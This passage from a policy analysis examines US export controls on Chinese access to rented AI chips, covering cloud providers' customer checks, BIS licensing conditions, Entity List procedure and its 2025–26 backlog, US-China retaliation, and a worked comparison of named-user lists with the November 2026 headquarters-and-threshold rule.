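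When a provider checks many accounts and few have ties to listed parties, false alerts can far outnumber true ones. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100,000 accounts have such ties, and its check catches 90% of those 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The provider gets 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 is correct.

If the provider checks only its 500 largest accounts, and 15 of the 20 are among them, it can expect 13 or 14 true alerts and about five false ones at the same error rates.

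| | All 100,000 accounts | The 500 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with ties to listed parties | 20 | 15 |
| True alerts, on average | 18 | 13.5 |
| False alerts, on average | 1,000 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.8% | 74% |
| Tied accounts the provider misses | 2 | 6.5, of which 5 are too small to check |
| Staff time, at two hours an alert | About 2,000 hours | About 37 hours |

Resolving the alerts takes one employee about a year in the first case and a week in the second. The work would probably suffer too, since someone who has dismissed 50 false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it.

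A provider that checks only its largest accounts misses more accounts than one that checks everyone, but not much more computing. If each of the 15 large accounts rents 1,000 chips and each of the five small ones rents eight, the small accounts rent only 40 of the 15,040 chips. On average, checking everyone catches the users of 13,536 chips, and checking only the largest accounts catches the users of 13,500.

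A government that wants to slow Chinese AI can ignore the five small users, because nobody trains a leading model on eight chips. But a military laboratory can do useful work with very few chips. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100 chips in 2025 would have been far below any threshold of this kind if it had rented them, and so would most of the universities in Reuters' tender documents. A provider could catch such users by screening its small accounts automatically and having staff review only close matches of both name and address.

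The example overstates how useful the check is because it treats the accounts that the check misses as a random tenth of the total. Those accounts are likely to belong to the customers who took the most care to hide, whereas an institute that orders under its own name is easy to catch and may also have the least to conceal.

### Telling BIS who the remote users are

In January 2026 BIS used the customer check as a condition for selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and promises case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. In return, the exporter has to provide several things about remote use:

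- confirmation that nobody on the Entity List, under certain Treasury sanctions, or meeting the definition of a military or military-intelligence end user will get remote access to the chips;
- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping such users out;
- a list of the intended cloud users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

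This is close to what Egan and Heim recommended. BIS bars named users and military users, and asks for information about the rest. It is also a working example of a named-user control on rented computing, though it covers only chips exported to China under one of these licences.

If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not pass on the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give a barred party remote access to such models. These conditions address the worry that a listed institute could take over a model trained by an unlisted company. Read literally, they would also stop a developer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do.

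This process is weak because nearly all the information comes from the buyer. A US exporter has to rely on the operator of a Chinese data centre to say who its customers are and to turn away Chinese companies that the US government has listed. BIS says it will routinely check that what exporters certify is accurate, but it would need the Chinese government's consent to inspect the data centre. The customer list also covers intended users, and a cloud company's customers change from month to month.

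BIS seems to have counted very little of the work involved. It expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, which is 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but hardly enough to find out who owns each of a cloud company's Chinese customers.

### Where a careful provider can still be fooled

**Hidden ownership** is the oldest problem. A provider tracing Apex's ownership would have found a Cayman Islands company before reaching Alibaba Group, which was not even hiding that it was the owner. A listed company that uses a trusted former executive as the owner on paper may leave no trace in any register. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Their other suggestion has held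 up better. Government investigators could spot-check customers who need huge amounts of computing directly, because there are so few of them.

**Resellers** buy cloud access from a provider and sell it to their own customers. Several of the Chinese institutions in Reuters' tenders used Amazon's cloud through Chinese intermediaries, so Amazon's direct customer was the intermediary. A provider can require a reseller to identify its customers and threaten to close the reseller's account if it doesn't, as the 2024 proposal would have required. But the provider learns only what the reseller tells it, and the reseller loses revenue when it turns a customer away.

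A customer can get around a threshold more directly by **splitting the work** between providers. If the customer with 4,000 chips rented 1,000 from each of four providers, it would reach only a quarter of the threshold at each by day 29, and none of them would get even the first warning. Training one model across four data centres is slower and more awkward than training it in one, but splitting the work is much less of a drawback if the customer wants to run several smaller experiments or serve a finished model to users.

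Egan and Heim suggested that competing providers could detect splitting within the limits of antitrust law by using a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest. They also noted that US antitrust authorities had accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, which may be a useful precedent. Sharing information in these ways does not reveal splitting if the customer uses a different name at each provider.

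### Objections from industry

Some companies told Commerce in 2021 that skilled hackers would get round any identity check. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of the later proposal but similarly argued that its remedies would be ineffective. This is a strong objection to checking every small account, because a hacker needs only one server for a few days and can rent it with a stolen card and someone else's passport. But a customer who wants 4,000 chips for a month has to sign a contract, pay millions of dollars and deal with the provider's engineers, which gives the provider many more chances to notice that something is wrong.

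Most respondents to Commerce also expected substantial costs. Banks' experience supports them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check ordinary savers as well as large companies, whereas Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a few rich providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

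That reply is out of date, because many of the data centres that matter now are neither American nor large. An owner like Derek Aw, the former bitcoin miner with 300 servers in Brisbane, has no compliance department. But he may also have few customers, and even a small firm can check one tenant who rents the whole building. The data centres in the worst position are probably mid-sized ones with a few hundred customers in several countries, no staff who can read Chinese company records, and a US licence they could lose by making a mistake.

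Identity checks also raise privacy concerns because they require providers to store the home addresses and identity numbers of company owners, though they need not expose anyone's data or models. Companies asked Commerce how this would fit with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce answered that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with such laws, saying they either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions. A German provider would want a firmer assurance before sending the US government a list of its customers.

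Companies also warned that foreign customers would leave for providers that asked fewer questions. This was a good argument against the 2024 proposal, which applied only to American providers, but it is weaker against a duty attached to the chips, which would also cover foreign providers that buy them.

A legal duty may achieve little unless somebody enforces it. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Cloud providers are similarly tempted not to ask who their customers are, since many export rules apply only to those with "knowledge". Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal, which resembles the one in the Export Administration Regulations, a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. BIS would still have to prove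 that the avoidance was deliberate.

### A headquarters test needs the same checks

A provider has to carry out almost every step of this check whether the rule covers named users or every Chinese company, because it cannot tell from Lion Bay's Singapore address whether the firm's ultimate parent is in Beijing. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence", apply to chip exporters and foreign chip factories as well as data centres. Greenberg Traurig gave exporters similar advice about the older headquarters rule for chip sales, telling them to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent is based before shipping.

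A headquarters test changes only the screening step. The provider checks where the customer's parent company has its headquarters instead of checking names against a list. It no longer has to match translated names, but it has to trace the parent of every sizeable customer. Under a list without an ownership rule, it could stop once it was satisfied that the customer itself was not listed or acting for someone who was. If the headquarters test has a computing threshold, the data centre also has to add up the computing that all its Chinese customers use. Morrison Foerster points out that the total can include several linked sites, and that a data centre can come under the rule later if its customers change.

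Alerts would be more reliable under a headquarters test because there are more Chinese companies than companies on the list. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to companies with headquarters in China. The same check would produce 1,800 true alerts and 980 false ones, so about 65% would be correct, compared with 1.8% for the list. But a front company with a convincing Singaporean owner would pass both tests.

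The companies that sell chips to cloud providers have already taken over some of the checking. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia wants small cloud companies to name their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia could notice one customer ordering from several clouds, which the cloud companies would struggle to do.

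*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply clouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies, although the November rule allows a certain amount. Such a ban is simpler to apply because nobody has to decide which Chinese customers are dangerous, but the cloud must still know which customers are Chinese. A list of named users could lead sellers to impose the same ban if they fear penalties for missing a disguised customer more than they value the other Chinese customers' business.

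## How a listing is approved, postponed and lifted

Even a careful cloud provider can check its customers only against names that BIS has published. A committee of several departments decides who goes on the Entity List, but the Commerce Department controls when the names are published. Since late 2025, Commerce has reportedly been withholding the names of Chinese companies that the committee had already approved for listing.

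### From proposal to publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out how this body, the End-User Review Committee, adds a company to the list:

1. Any member department proposes the company to the committee's chair, who comes from Commerce.
2. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough. The committee also settles the terms of the entry, such as which items need a licence.
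3. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a panel of more senior officials, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.
4. BIS drafts the entry and publishes it. The committee's decision counts as clearance from every department, so the entry needs no further review.
5. Suppliers who still want to deal with the company apply for licences. Departments that disagree about an application can appeal to the same senior bodies.

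The committee must vote by a deadline, but no deadline requires BIS to publish the result. If the Treasury takes no part, State, Defense and Energy can approve a listing over Commerce's objection, but the procedure gives them no way to make Commerce publish it.

Getting off the list is harder. The company writes to the chair with its reasons and evidence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates takes 15 hours. The committee then has the same 30 days, but it must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry, so a single department can block a removal in the committee, though the others can appeal. The company has no further appeal within the Commerce Department. According to BIS, the committee is also supposed to check every year whether the grounds for each listing still hold.

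The voting rules are reversed for foreign companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance as trustworthy. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve such a company and only a majority to drop it. Under both sets of rules, it is easier to restrict a company than to relax a restriction.

The unanimity rule could complicate a control on rented computing. If Congress gives BIS power over remote access, adding rented computing to existing entries one at a time would presumably count as changing them, so each change would need a unanimous vote. BIS could avoid those votes by amending the general Entity List rule, but other departments would have to review that amendment through the ordinary process.

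### How Arrow got off the list

On 8 October 2025 BIS listed the Chinese trading company of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, along with an Arrow company in Hong Kong and six other names BIS treated as its aliases. Investigators had recovered drones used by Iran-backed groups in the Middle East, and BIS had traced American components in them to sales tied to these companies.

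Less than two weeks later, Arrow announced that the Commerce Department was reversing the restrictions and had sent a letter lifting them until they were formally removed. Commerce gave no reason at the time, according to Reuters' *Quiet Backpedaling Seen on Some US Export Controls* (2025). The formal removal took effect on 10 November, 33 days after the listing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the agency said it had received information about how the six names were related to Arrow's Chinese company, and promises of better export compliance, but it did not mention the drones.

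The Hong Kong company is still on the list, and suppliers need a licence to send it any item subject to the EAR. Arrow says this company was never its affiliate, although the six names were. If that is right, BIS had misunderstood which companies were affiliated, and the removal procedure corrected the mistake quickly.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on the same day that it formally removed Arrow. The timing is weak evidence that the truce with Beijing explains the removal, because Arrow already had its letter in October, before Presidents Trump and Xi met. Arrow was also an unusually well-placed petitioner, with an American parent that had sales of $28 billion in 2024. A Chinese company accused of supplying the army would be unlikely to get all the departments to agree within a month.

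### What a court can review

BIS listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, in July 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company disputed the finding and petitioned for removal, but it was still on the list two years later.

Changji Esquel also sued. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control statute, exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so companies generally can't argue that a decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence, as they usually would when challenging a federal agency. Changji Esquel therefore sought an emergency order on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. A district court refused because it found this argument unlikely to succeed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

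This makes an Entity List entry safer from lawsuits than a place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon's list has no such exemption, and Alibaba won a reprieve from it in July 2026. The Entity List's exemption also makes mistakes harder to correct. In a law-review comment, Moloney (2025) criticises Entity List decisions for their lack of transparency, long delays and the limited role of the courts. With so little outside review, whether a company is added or removed depends heavily on what the departments and the White House want.

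### More than 100 names in a drawer

The committee approved DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT for the list in 2025, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026. Commerce had not published either name, and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks had also yet to be listed. One source said at least 75 Chinese companies in chipmaking, chipmaking equipment and AI models had gone through the committee.

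Several people told Reuters anonymously that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but the public record fits their account. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) calculates that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have published about seven sets of names between October 2025 and late June 2026, but it published none.

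A staff shortage could explain some of the delay, since BIS was slow with its other work too. But it seems a poor explanation where the vote to list a company had already passed, because officials had done most of the work by then.

BIS has added names since, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had listed DeepSeek or CXMT, at least eleven months after the committee approved their listing. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported the addition of Megaspeed on 23 November. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS listed all seven companies in that batch under South-East Asian countries and none under China. Nobody outside the government can tell whether any of the seven came from the backlog, because its full contents are secret.

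The delay probably matters more for obscure companies than for famous ones. Any supplier can read in the news that US officials distrust DeepSeek. But one of Reuters' sources said the backlog also included little-known Chinese companies that had supplied parts for Russian drones found in Poland, and American suppliers may not know what those companies do. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. If BIS had relied on the Entity List to control cloud computing in 2026, a data centre in Johor could have searched the list for any of these companies without finding them.

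Existing entries also go out of date during a pause. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

### Retaliation and the truce

China has lists of its own, and it has used them against American companies in disputes over both tariffs and listings.

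| Date | Measure | What it was connected with |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | China puts 16 US entities on its export control list and 11 on its "unreliable entity list" | The timing points to US tariffs |
| 29 September 2025 | The US Affiliates Rule takes effect | Evasion of the Entity List through subsidiaries |
| 9 October 2025 | China announces wider controls on rare earths | Retaliation for the Affiliates Rule, on Koren and Spicher's account of that autumn |
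| 10 November 2025 | The US suspends the Affiliates Rule, and China pauses its rare-earth controls | The Trump–Xi summit and trade talks |
| 22 June 2026 | China bans exports of dual-use goods to 10 US entities | New names on the Pentagon's list |
| 10 November 2026 | China suspends its April 2025 measures for two more months, a day after the US extends its own suspension | Trade talks, according to Beijing |

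The clearest case of retaliation for a listing came in June 2026, over a US military list that does not stop anyone from selling to the Chinese companies on it. China's commerce ministry said it put ten US entities on its export control list after Washington added Chinese companies to the military list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ten included drone makers, defence contractors and two US rare earth producers. China's finance ministry restricted another 46 US firms in government procurement the same day, according to the South China Morning Post's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list, restricts 46 others* (2026).

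The evidence is less direct for the rare-earth controls, which followed the Affiliates Rule by ten days. Koren and Spicher attribute China's retaliation to that rule, which by one estimate extended restrictions to 20,000 companies in China alone. That number makes their explanation plausible, but the two countries were also in a trade war. Listing Chinese companies does not always bring such a reaction. BIS had listed 23 of them earlier in September while high-level talks were under way, according to Kharon.

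The April 2025 measures look like a response to tariffs. President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world's countries on 2 April, and two days later Beijing put the 11 companies on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trade with China and from new investment there. Beijing has since linked these measures to the wider truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes the latest two-month extension of the suspension as part of carrying out what the two sides agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, held from 20 to 23 September 2026 according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

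Under China's suspension, exporters still have to apply for a licence to send dual-use goods to the 16 entities. The ministry now reviews each application instead of banning these exports.

The US extension, to 10 January 2027, is as long as the Chinese one, so the two governments probably coordinated. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the US extension as part of the truce. Tariffs, rare earths and company lists are now negotiated together, so it is hard to tell what Washington gave up in return for which Chinese concession.

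### Are individual listings easier to adjust?

Supporters of naming users can point out that it lets BIS restrict one company but not its competitors, tailor the terms, and lift the restriction if it was a mistake. The Arrow case supports this argument. BIS can also ease a restriction without changing the entry, by granting licences for particular sales.

But adjusting a listing is harder than this suggests, because the committee must vote unanimously to change a listing's terms, though it can choose narrow ones by majority when it first lists a company. If BIS listed ByteDance and then decided to exempt its recommender systems, one department could block the change in the committee.

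The government can also reverse a listing for reasons that have little to do with the listed organization. In November 2023 the Biden administration delisted the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security. The State Department called the listing a "barrier" to cooperation against fentanyl (Ching 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). A Commerce official later told Congress that Beijing had taken "concrete actions" since the removal, but that it was too early for measurable results (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*). Four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, asked Commerce to relist the institute.

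That trade is defensible. Fentanyl was killing a great many Americans, and giving a police laboratory access to American equipment may have been a small concession for Chinese help. A pause in rare-earth controls may likewise be worth more to the United States than 100 new entries on a list. But such trades mean suppliers can no longer use the list to tell which companies the government thinks are dangerous. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the lack of new names showed trade policy "overshadowing" a national security tool.

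Not every name becomes a bargaining chip. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu during the truce, and BIS listed Megaspeed. Delaying listings has not earned much goodwill from China either. After Reuters reported the backlog, a Chinese professor called the delay a "positive signal" in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), but China retaliated over the Pentagon's list five days later. Since late 2025, however, BIS has apparently been reluctant to create new entries for companies in China. This is a serious problem for a cloud control because most of the users BIS would want to name are based there.

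### Does a general rule avoid the bargaining?

A general rule applies to new companies automatically, so officials don't have to risk a new dispute with Beijing over each one. But they can still bargain over the rule as a whole. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, and it dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule before its main requirements took effect.

Other general rules have been more durable. The licence requirement for selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in China has been in force since November 2023, and BIS reaffirmed it during the truce. BIS also introduced its remote-access rule ten days after it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. But Beijing has threatened countermeasures, and the current suspensions expire about a month before existing data centres need their licences. The two governments could therefore easily negotiate over the remote-access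 rule too.

Suspending a general rule weakens export controls more at once than postponing a single listing. One notice from BIS lifted the Affiliates Rule's restrictions on thousands of Chinese companies, though existing Entity List entries stayed in force. But BIS had to publish that notice with an end date, so exporters and Congress knew about it immediately. BIS could hold back DeepSeek's listing without announcing it, and the public learned of the committee's decision only because people talked to Reuters.

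Congress could reduce that secrecy by setting a deadline for publishing approved names, or by requiring BIS to report the size of the backlog. Either would make it harder to postpone a company's listing after the vote. But officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with Beijing could still decline to propose the company.

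## Named users or all Chinese companies: the two approaches compared

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section covers companies headquartered in China, whether or not they are named on a list. It therefore covers DeepSeek, although BIS has never published the committee's decision to list the company. But it applies only above a certain amount of computing, so it can miss small military users that a list could name.

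### What the rule controls

The official text of the rule requires a licence for exporting, reexporting or transferring an advanced chip, three acts that the EAR already covered. Under the new condition, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The text does not make remote access itself an export, although some summaries describe it that way, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

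Renting computing is still a service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier opinions on the cloud without completely overturning them. In practice, this makes little difference to a data centre that takes on new Chinese customers. If it starts serving them on a significant scale after receiving its chips, the chips have a new use, and the owner or operator needs a licence for that change. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

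US export law normally doesn't cover a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US parts, an allowance foreign manufacturers often rely on. Section 744.24 also removes this allowance, so a US-origin chip is still covered after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it could approve a data centre that serves a Chinese car maker and refuse one that serves a missile designer. If it does, it will be choosing among users by name, but in licence decisions that it normally keeps confidential.

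### How many chips it takes

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

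| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip, from published speeds | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

The 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would be about seven times the threshold. Fewer than five of the 32 racks would have reached it.

BIS measures the computing power that a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers, so a company can come under the rule because of how much other Chinese customers rent. Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 500 H100s to a Beijing game developer and 200 to a bank in Shenzhen. Together they have 11.1 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. If a Shanghai car maker then rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million. The operator now needs a licence, and so does anyone who knowingly sells it additional advanced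 chips, even if those chips are for its Japanese customers.

An operator cannot avoid this by dividing its customers between "linked" data centres, because BIS counts them together. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

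The total does not combine chips that a customer rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten such operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator reaching the threshold, provided the operators had few other Chinese customers. Chips spread across operators in this way would be better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

Even a single site below the threshold can train a substantial model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. About 760 H100s would supply that many chip-hours in five months. Leading models now take far more computing to train, so the threshold hinders a company trying to match them more than one satisfied with a model that meets the standard of two years ago.

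The threshold is poorly suited to the military and university cases that have become public. The 4,000 A100s sought by the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China would exceed it, but the 80 that Tsinghua University wanted would be only 3% of it. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s would have reached 2% if it had rented them. Section 744.24 does not restrict users this small unless they share a data centre with larger Chinese customers.

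### Existing customers and recommender systems

Existing data centres have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The deadline is the same for a provider with five years left on a Chinese contract as for one that rents by the hour. Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

BIS may change these arrangements, because it issued the measure as an interim final rule and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS could revise both before the February deadline, though it would have only four weeks after comments close.

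The exception for commercial recommender systems could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba. These systems determine which video or product a user sees next, and large ones need many advanced chips.

However, the same chips can also train a language model. Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos and moves 2,000 of them to a new chatbot. The chatbot alone is now well above the threshold, but the provider may see only that the chips are as busy as before. To rely on the exception, the provider has to trust the customer or look much more closely at what the customer is doing.

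A full ban on a named user would avoid this problem because the provider wouldn't have to distinguish between uses. But a list that included ByteDance would probably need the same exception, and so would have the same problem.

### Data centres in the United States

Stan describes the licence requirement as covering any data centre, anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text includes the words "wherever located", but elsewhere it refers to "overseas" or "foreign" data centres, and the BIS announcement uses the term "third countries". Like BIS's other chip controls, section 744.24 does not apply to a chip that stays in the United States.

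The chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman note in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Replacing the headquarters test with a list of named users would leave the same gap.

### The same 1,000 renters under each approach

To compare the two approaches, suppose that 1,000 Chinese companies and institutes rent advanced chips abroad, and that 50 of them do military or security work that the US government wants to stop. BIS lists 40 names, 30 of which belong to those 50.

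Counted by users, the list has a precision of 75% (30/40) and a coverage of 60% (30/50). Restricting all 1,000 users has a precision of 5% (50/1,000) and, in theory, a coverage of 100%.

To measure computing as well, suppose the 1,000 renters divide like this:

| Size of renter | Number | H100-equivalents each | How many are among the 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 60,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 90 | 700 | 9 |
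| Small | 900 | 8 | 40 |

Together they rent 670,200 H100-equivalents. The 50 users of concern have 66,620 of these, and one large company accounts for 90% of that amount.

Suppose the 30 correct names on the list are the large company, six medium-sized users and 23 small ones, while the ten mistakes are all small. The correctly listed users have 64,384 H100-equivalents, so the list covers 97% of the computing it is meant to stop. If BIS misses the large company and lists a seventh medium-sized user instead, 30 of the 40 names are still right, but the list covers only 5,084 H100-equivalents, or 8%.

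If the ten large companies exceed the threshold wherever they rent, and each of the others uses a data centre with no other Chinese customers, the November rule restricts only those ten.

| Approach | Users restricted | Precision by users | Coverage by users | Precision by computing | Coverage by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with the large company | 40 | 75% | 60% | nearly 100% | 97% |
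| List without it | 40 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 8% |
| All Chinese companies, no threshold | 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| November rule | 10 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 90% |

The November rule looks very good when judged by computing, because it restricts the one company that has most of it, but very bad when judged by number of users, because it misses 49 of the 50 users of concern. Eight chips, or 700, might be enough for users like those 49 to test a targeting system.

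If the smaller renters shared data centres with the large ones, the rule would affect all 1,000. Its actual coverage would lie between the last two rows, and to calculate it BIS would have to know which companies rent in which data centres.

The table does not account for evasion, which would probably reduce the coverage of a named-user list more than that of a rule covering all Chinese companies. A listed company could try to get access through an unlisted Chinese affiliate, whereas under the broader rule it would need a front with a non-Chinese parent.

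All these figures are also based on the assumption that the government wants to stop military and security work. BIS cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as reasons for the November rule, but the rule also has the wider aim of holding back Chinese companies' advanced models. Under that wider aim, all 670,200 H100-equivalents in the example are targets, except any used for harmless recommendation systems. The 40-name list then covers about 10% of them if it includes the large company and less than 1% if it doesn't. A list of only the ten large companies would cover 90%, the same share as the November rule.

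### Could a short list cover most rented computing?

Whether ten or 20 names would be enough depends on the largest customers' share of the rented computing. There seems to be no public breakdown by company of the 670,000 H100-equivalents that China could be renting, but the known deals give some idea of scale.

If the 15,000 chips in Tencent's contract with a Japanese provider were B200s, they were equivalent to about 34,000 H100s by TPP, or 5% of the 670,000 total. Twenty contracts of that size would account for the whole total, or about 30 if the true total were a million. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta were equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, less than 1% of 670,000.

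Alibaba's and ByteDance's reported training in South-East Asia also suggests that a few companies dominate the market, so a list of ten to 20 large developers could probably cover most of the rented computing. The exact share is a guess, because a big company may sign several contracts through subsidiaries and small renters leave little public trace.

Most of these companies are not the users that proponents of naming wanted to restrict: PLA institutes and companies complicit in surveillance. DeepSeek may belong in both groups if US officials are right that it helps the military, but the number of chips it rents is not public.

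A list of the large AI developers would leave Chinese banks and car makers free to rent cloud computing. But BIS would have to defend the list openly as a way to slow Chinese AI, since the agency could not show that every company on it supplied the army.

### What each approach costs suppliers

Listing a company can hurt its suppliers well beyond the sales they lose to it. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Federal Reserve paper (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. Their shares lost about $130 billion in value relative to the market, and bank lending to them declined, as did their profitability and employment. The paper found no evidence that the suppliers replaced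 the Chinese customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

A list may therefore be much less precise in practice than it looks on paper. If BIS restricts 40 companies and nervous suppliers drop another 100, the list affects 140. The study is an imperfect guide to cloud computing, though, because a provider that loses one tenant can rent the same chips to somebody else, while a manufacturer may have designed a part for one customer. Falls in share prices also reflect what investors expect governments to do next.

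A headquarters test can likewise restrict more than the law requires. Some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly refuse to supply cloud providers that have any Chinese tenants, so for those providers the threshold in practice is zero rather than the legal 760 H100s.

At $2 per chip per hour, the 1,000 companies in the invented population pay about $11.7 billion a year in rent. A complete ban would put all of that at risk, and the November rule would put about $10.5 billion at risk. The list would put $1.1 billion at risk if it included the large company and $90 million if it did not. The large company therefore accounts for nearly all of the list's coverage and nearly all of the revenue it puts at risk. These figures are upper limits on the direct loss, since BIS may grant licences and other customers may rent the chips instead.

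Actual losses since November are harder to interpret. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The delayed business may come back, and the figure does not show how much of the total was Chinese.

Nanos and colleagues collected other reports of disruption:

- Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to Chosun Biz.
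- Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.
- Data-centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

At least the first two reports are weak evidence about the headquarters test, because the rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia and four other countries, even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS could have combined that requirement with a list of named users and caused much of the same disruption. The reports about Chinese tenants and bank loans are stronger evidence about the headquarters test, because a lender has good reason to worry about a data centre whose main customer may need the US government's permission to stay.

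None of these reports shows data centres replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. An operator selling its Nvidia chips might be planning to do that or might just need the money. The incentive to switch is strongest for a data centre built for one large Chinese tenant, because it could lose nearly all its income by giving up that tenant. A list of small military users would give hardly any data centre this incentive. Chinese suppliers have few chips to export for now, as Tan reported, but a contract of five to seven years could easily outlast that shortage.

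### Effects on Chinese developers

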